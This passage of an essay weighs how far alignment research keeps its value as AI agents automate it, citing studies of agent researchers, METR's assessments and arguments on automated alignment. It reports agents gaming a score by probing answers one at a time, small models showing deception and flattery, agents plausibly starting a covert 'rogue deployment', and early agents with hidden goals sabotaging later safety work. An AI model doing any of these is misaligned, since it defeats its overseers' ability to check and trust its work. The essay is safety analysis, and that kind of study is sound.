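|---|---|---|
| Problem statements | High | How people can check work they do not understand is a question about any advanced AI |
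| Trained people | High | They can learn a new method and bring their experience with them |
| Test environments | Medium | A task can outlast a method, but models may master it or learn to recognise it as a test |
| Datasets | Medium for human judgments, low for one model's behaviour | What people want changes more slowly than models do |
| Model-specific techniques | Low | They depend on details that the next model may not share |

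A highly rated output is not necessarily valuable. A good problem statement, if lost, might take a week to rewrite, while a good researcher takes years to train. Ord's argument also favours people, since they can work on whatever turns out to matter, just as money can fund it. However, their skills carry over only if they are willing to switch methods.

### AI systems that do alignment research

AI systems can now do some alignment research themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The measure of success is

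share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ideal student − teacher)

where the ideal student is the strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent and the ideal student 80 percent, the student has recovered 15/20 = 0.75 of the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

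The agents' methods did not always carry over. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming, but another failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production version of Claude, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise, which fits the low rating for model-specific techniques. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. For example, they changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which answers were correct.

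In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents the more practical task of finding training methods that reduce ten known failures in small models, such as deception, flattering the user's opinions and giving in to disguised harmful requests. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. An evaluation program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

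A method's score for each failure was the geometric mean, across several tests, of the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on one test and nothing on another would score √(0.9 × 0) = 0, so the agents could not succeed by improving on a single test. The best methods scored from 26 percent for flattery to 96 percent for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They also helped on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Techniques can therefore carry over between similar models, but this is little evidence that they would work on a different kind of AI.

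The agents were compared with 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

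It is unclear whether the agents benefit from human direction. Chen and colleagues ran 30 trials that started from a human idea and 30 that did not, and the two groups did about equally well. But Wen and colleagues found that agents progressed faster and further when each began with a different research direction.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found training data that closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The data had only about 2,400 examples, whereas published training methods for other models have used hundreds of thousands or more. If small datasets are enough elsewhere, large alignment datasets will be easy to replace. But the experiment measured only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and full alignment training for a released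 model has to cover much more.

People still chose the failures and the tests. Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which describes the result better. The agents needed a score to optimise, and there is none for failures that nobody has yet learned to measure.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

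Agents can also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying this. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speedup, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant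 contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work. Alignment research includes a lot of this more complex work.

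Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the effect on individual researchers must be much larger than twofold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she points out that better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more training computation. If only the algorithms are improving faster, their rate of improvement must have risen by more than the overall rate, perhaps two to three times. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A simple model is

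rate of better algorithms = √(researchers' work × computing for experiments)

Assuming this rate grows with the square root of the work, doubling it with the same computing power takes four times as much work and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

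If alignment research sped up tenfold, a project that used to take a year would take about five weeks, but new methods would also arrive sooner. In the earlier example, if each year brought two years' worth of progress, the yearly chance of replacement would rise from 15 to 28 percent (1 − 0.85²), and agendas A and B would tie after two and a half years. But if dangerous AI also arrived twice as soon, the chance of replacement before people needed the work would stay the same. So p depends on how much research happens before people need the method, not on how many years pass.

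Researchers should not trust any particular estimate of that chance much. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

### Cheap to redo, or needed to judge the machines

These results could mean that much human alignment research will soon take little effort to redo. If a program can score a project's results, agents may be able to repeat the project in a few days, and finishing it now gains only a short head start. Ord's reasons for postponing specific work would then apply even though the danger is closer than he assumed.

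Human research may also be needed more than before, because somebody has to judge what the agents produce. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research depends on judgments with no clear test of success, such as whether a model's honesty in experiments shows how it will behave when it has real power. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. They may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

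Agents built from the same model are also likely to share blind spots. Suppose five studies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly finding a dangerous model safe. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong only once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). But if they share an assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, and every study is wrong when it is false, the chance that all five are wrong is at least 5 percent. Agreement among many studies can therefore make people far too confident that a model is safe.

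Most sciences can recover from such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and later experiments and theory corrected them. But alignment researchers might discover their error only when a dangerous system is released.

Doing more alignment research by hand would not solve this completely. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgment on these questions is systematically flawed too, and they want better ways to train and supervise agents on work that is hard to check. For now, checking is manageable. Wen and colleagues could still understand their agents' ideas, and verifying them took far less time than coming up with them would have.

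Experiments suggest that agents will be able to redo human work cheaply, but they tested only problems with a reliable score. The case for human judges concerns problems without such a score and rests mostly on argument. Both claims could therefore be right about different work. Someone who adjusts a model by hand to do better on an existing deception test is probably doing work that agents will soon do for a few dollars. It is harder to replace someone who investigates whether the test detects the kind of deception that matters. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the main bottleneck to move from generating and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

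### Protecting the systems people use now

Even an agenda with no carry-over can be worth pursuing if it does enough good before something replaces it. Météo translated weather forecasts for years although later systems used none of its grammar. Adding U for the benefits before replacement gives

expected value = U + V × [(1 − p) + p × f]

If agenda A provides 2 units of benefit this way, it stays ahead of B for about nine years instead of five, and if it provides 4 units, it never falls behind.

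Current systems already give some reason for concern. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people's knowledge. That is a much weaker claim than saying they could cause a catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July 2026 models were low.

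Today's systems will also help build and test their successors. Under the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps establish that the next one is safe, so a first generation with hidden goals could sabotage all the later work. A monitoring method that works on 2026 models but not on 2028 models could still be very valuable if it catches such sabotage in time.

U should include only benefits that would not have happened anyway. Companies have commercial reasons to fix failures that annoy their customers, so outside researchers may add more by working on failures that customers rarely see, such as an agent hiding what it has done.
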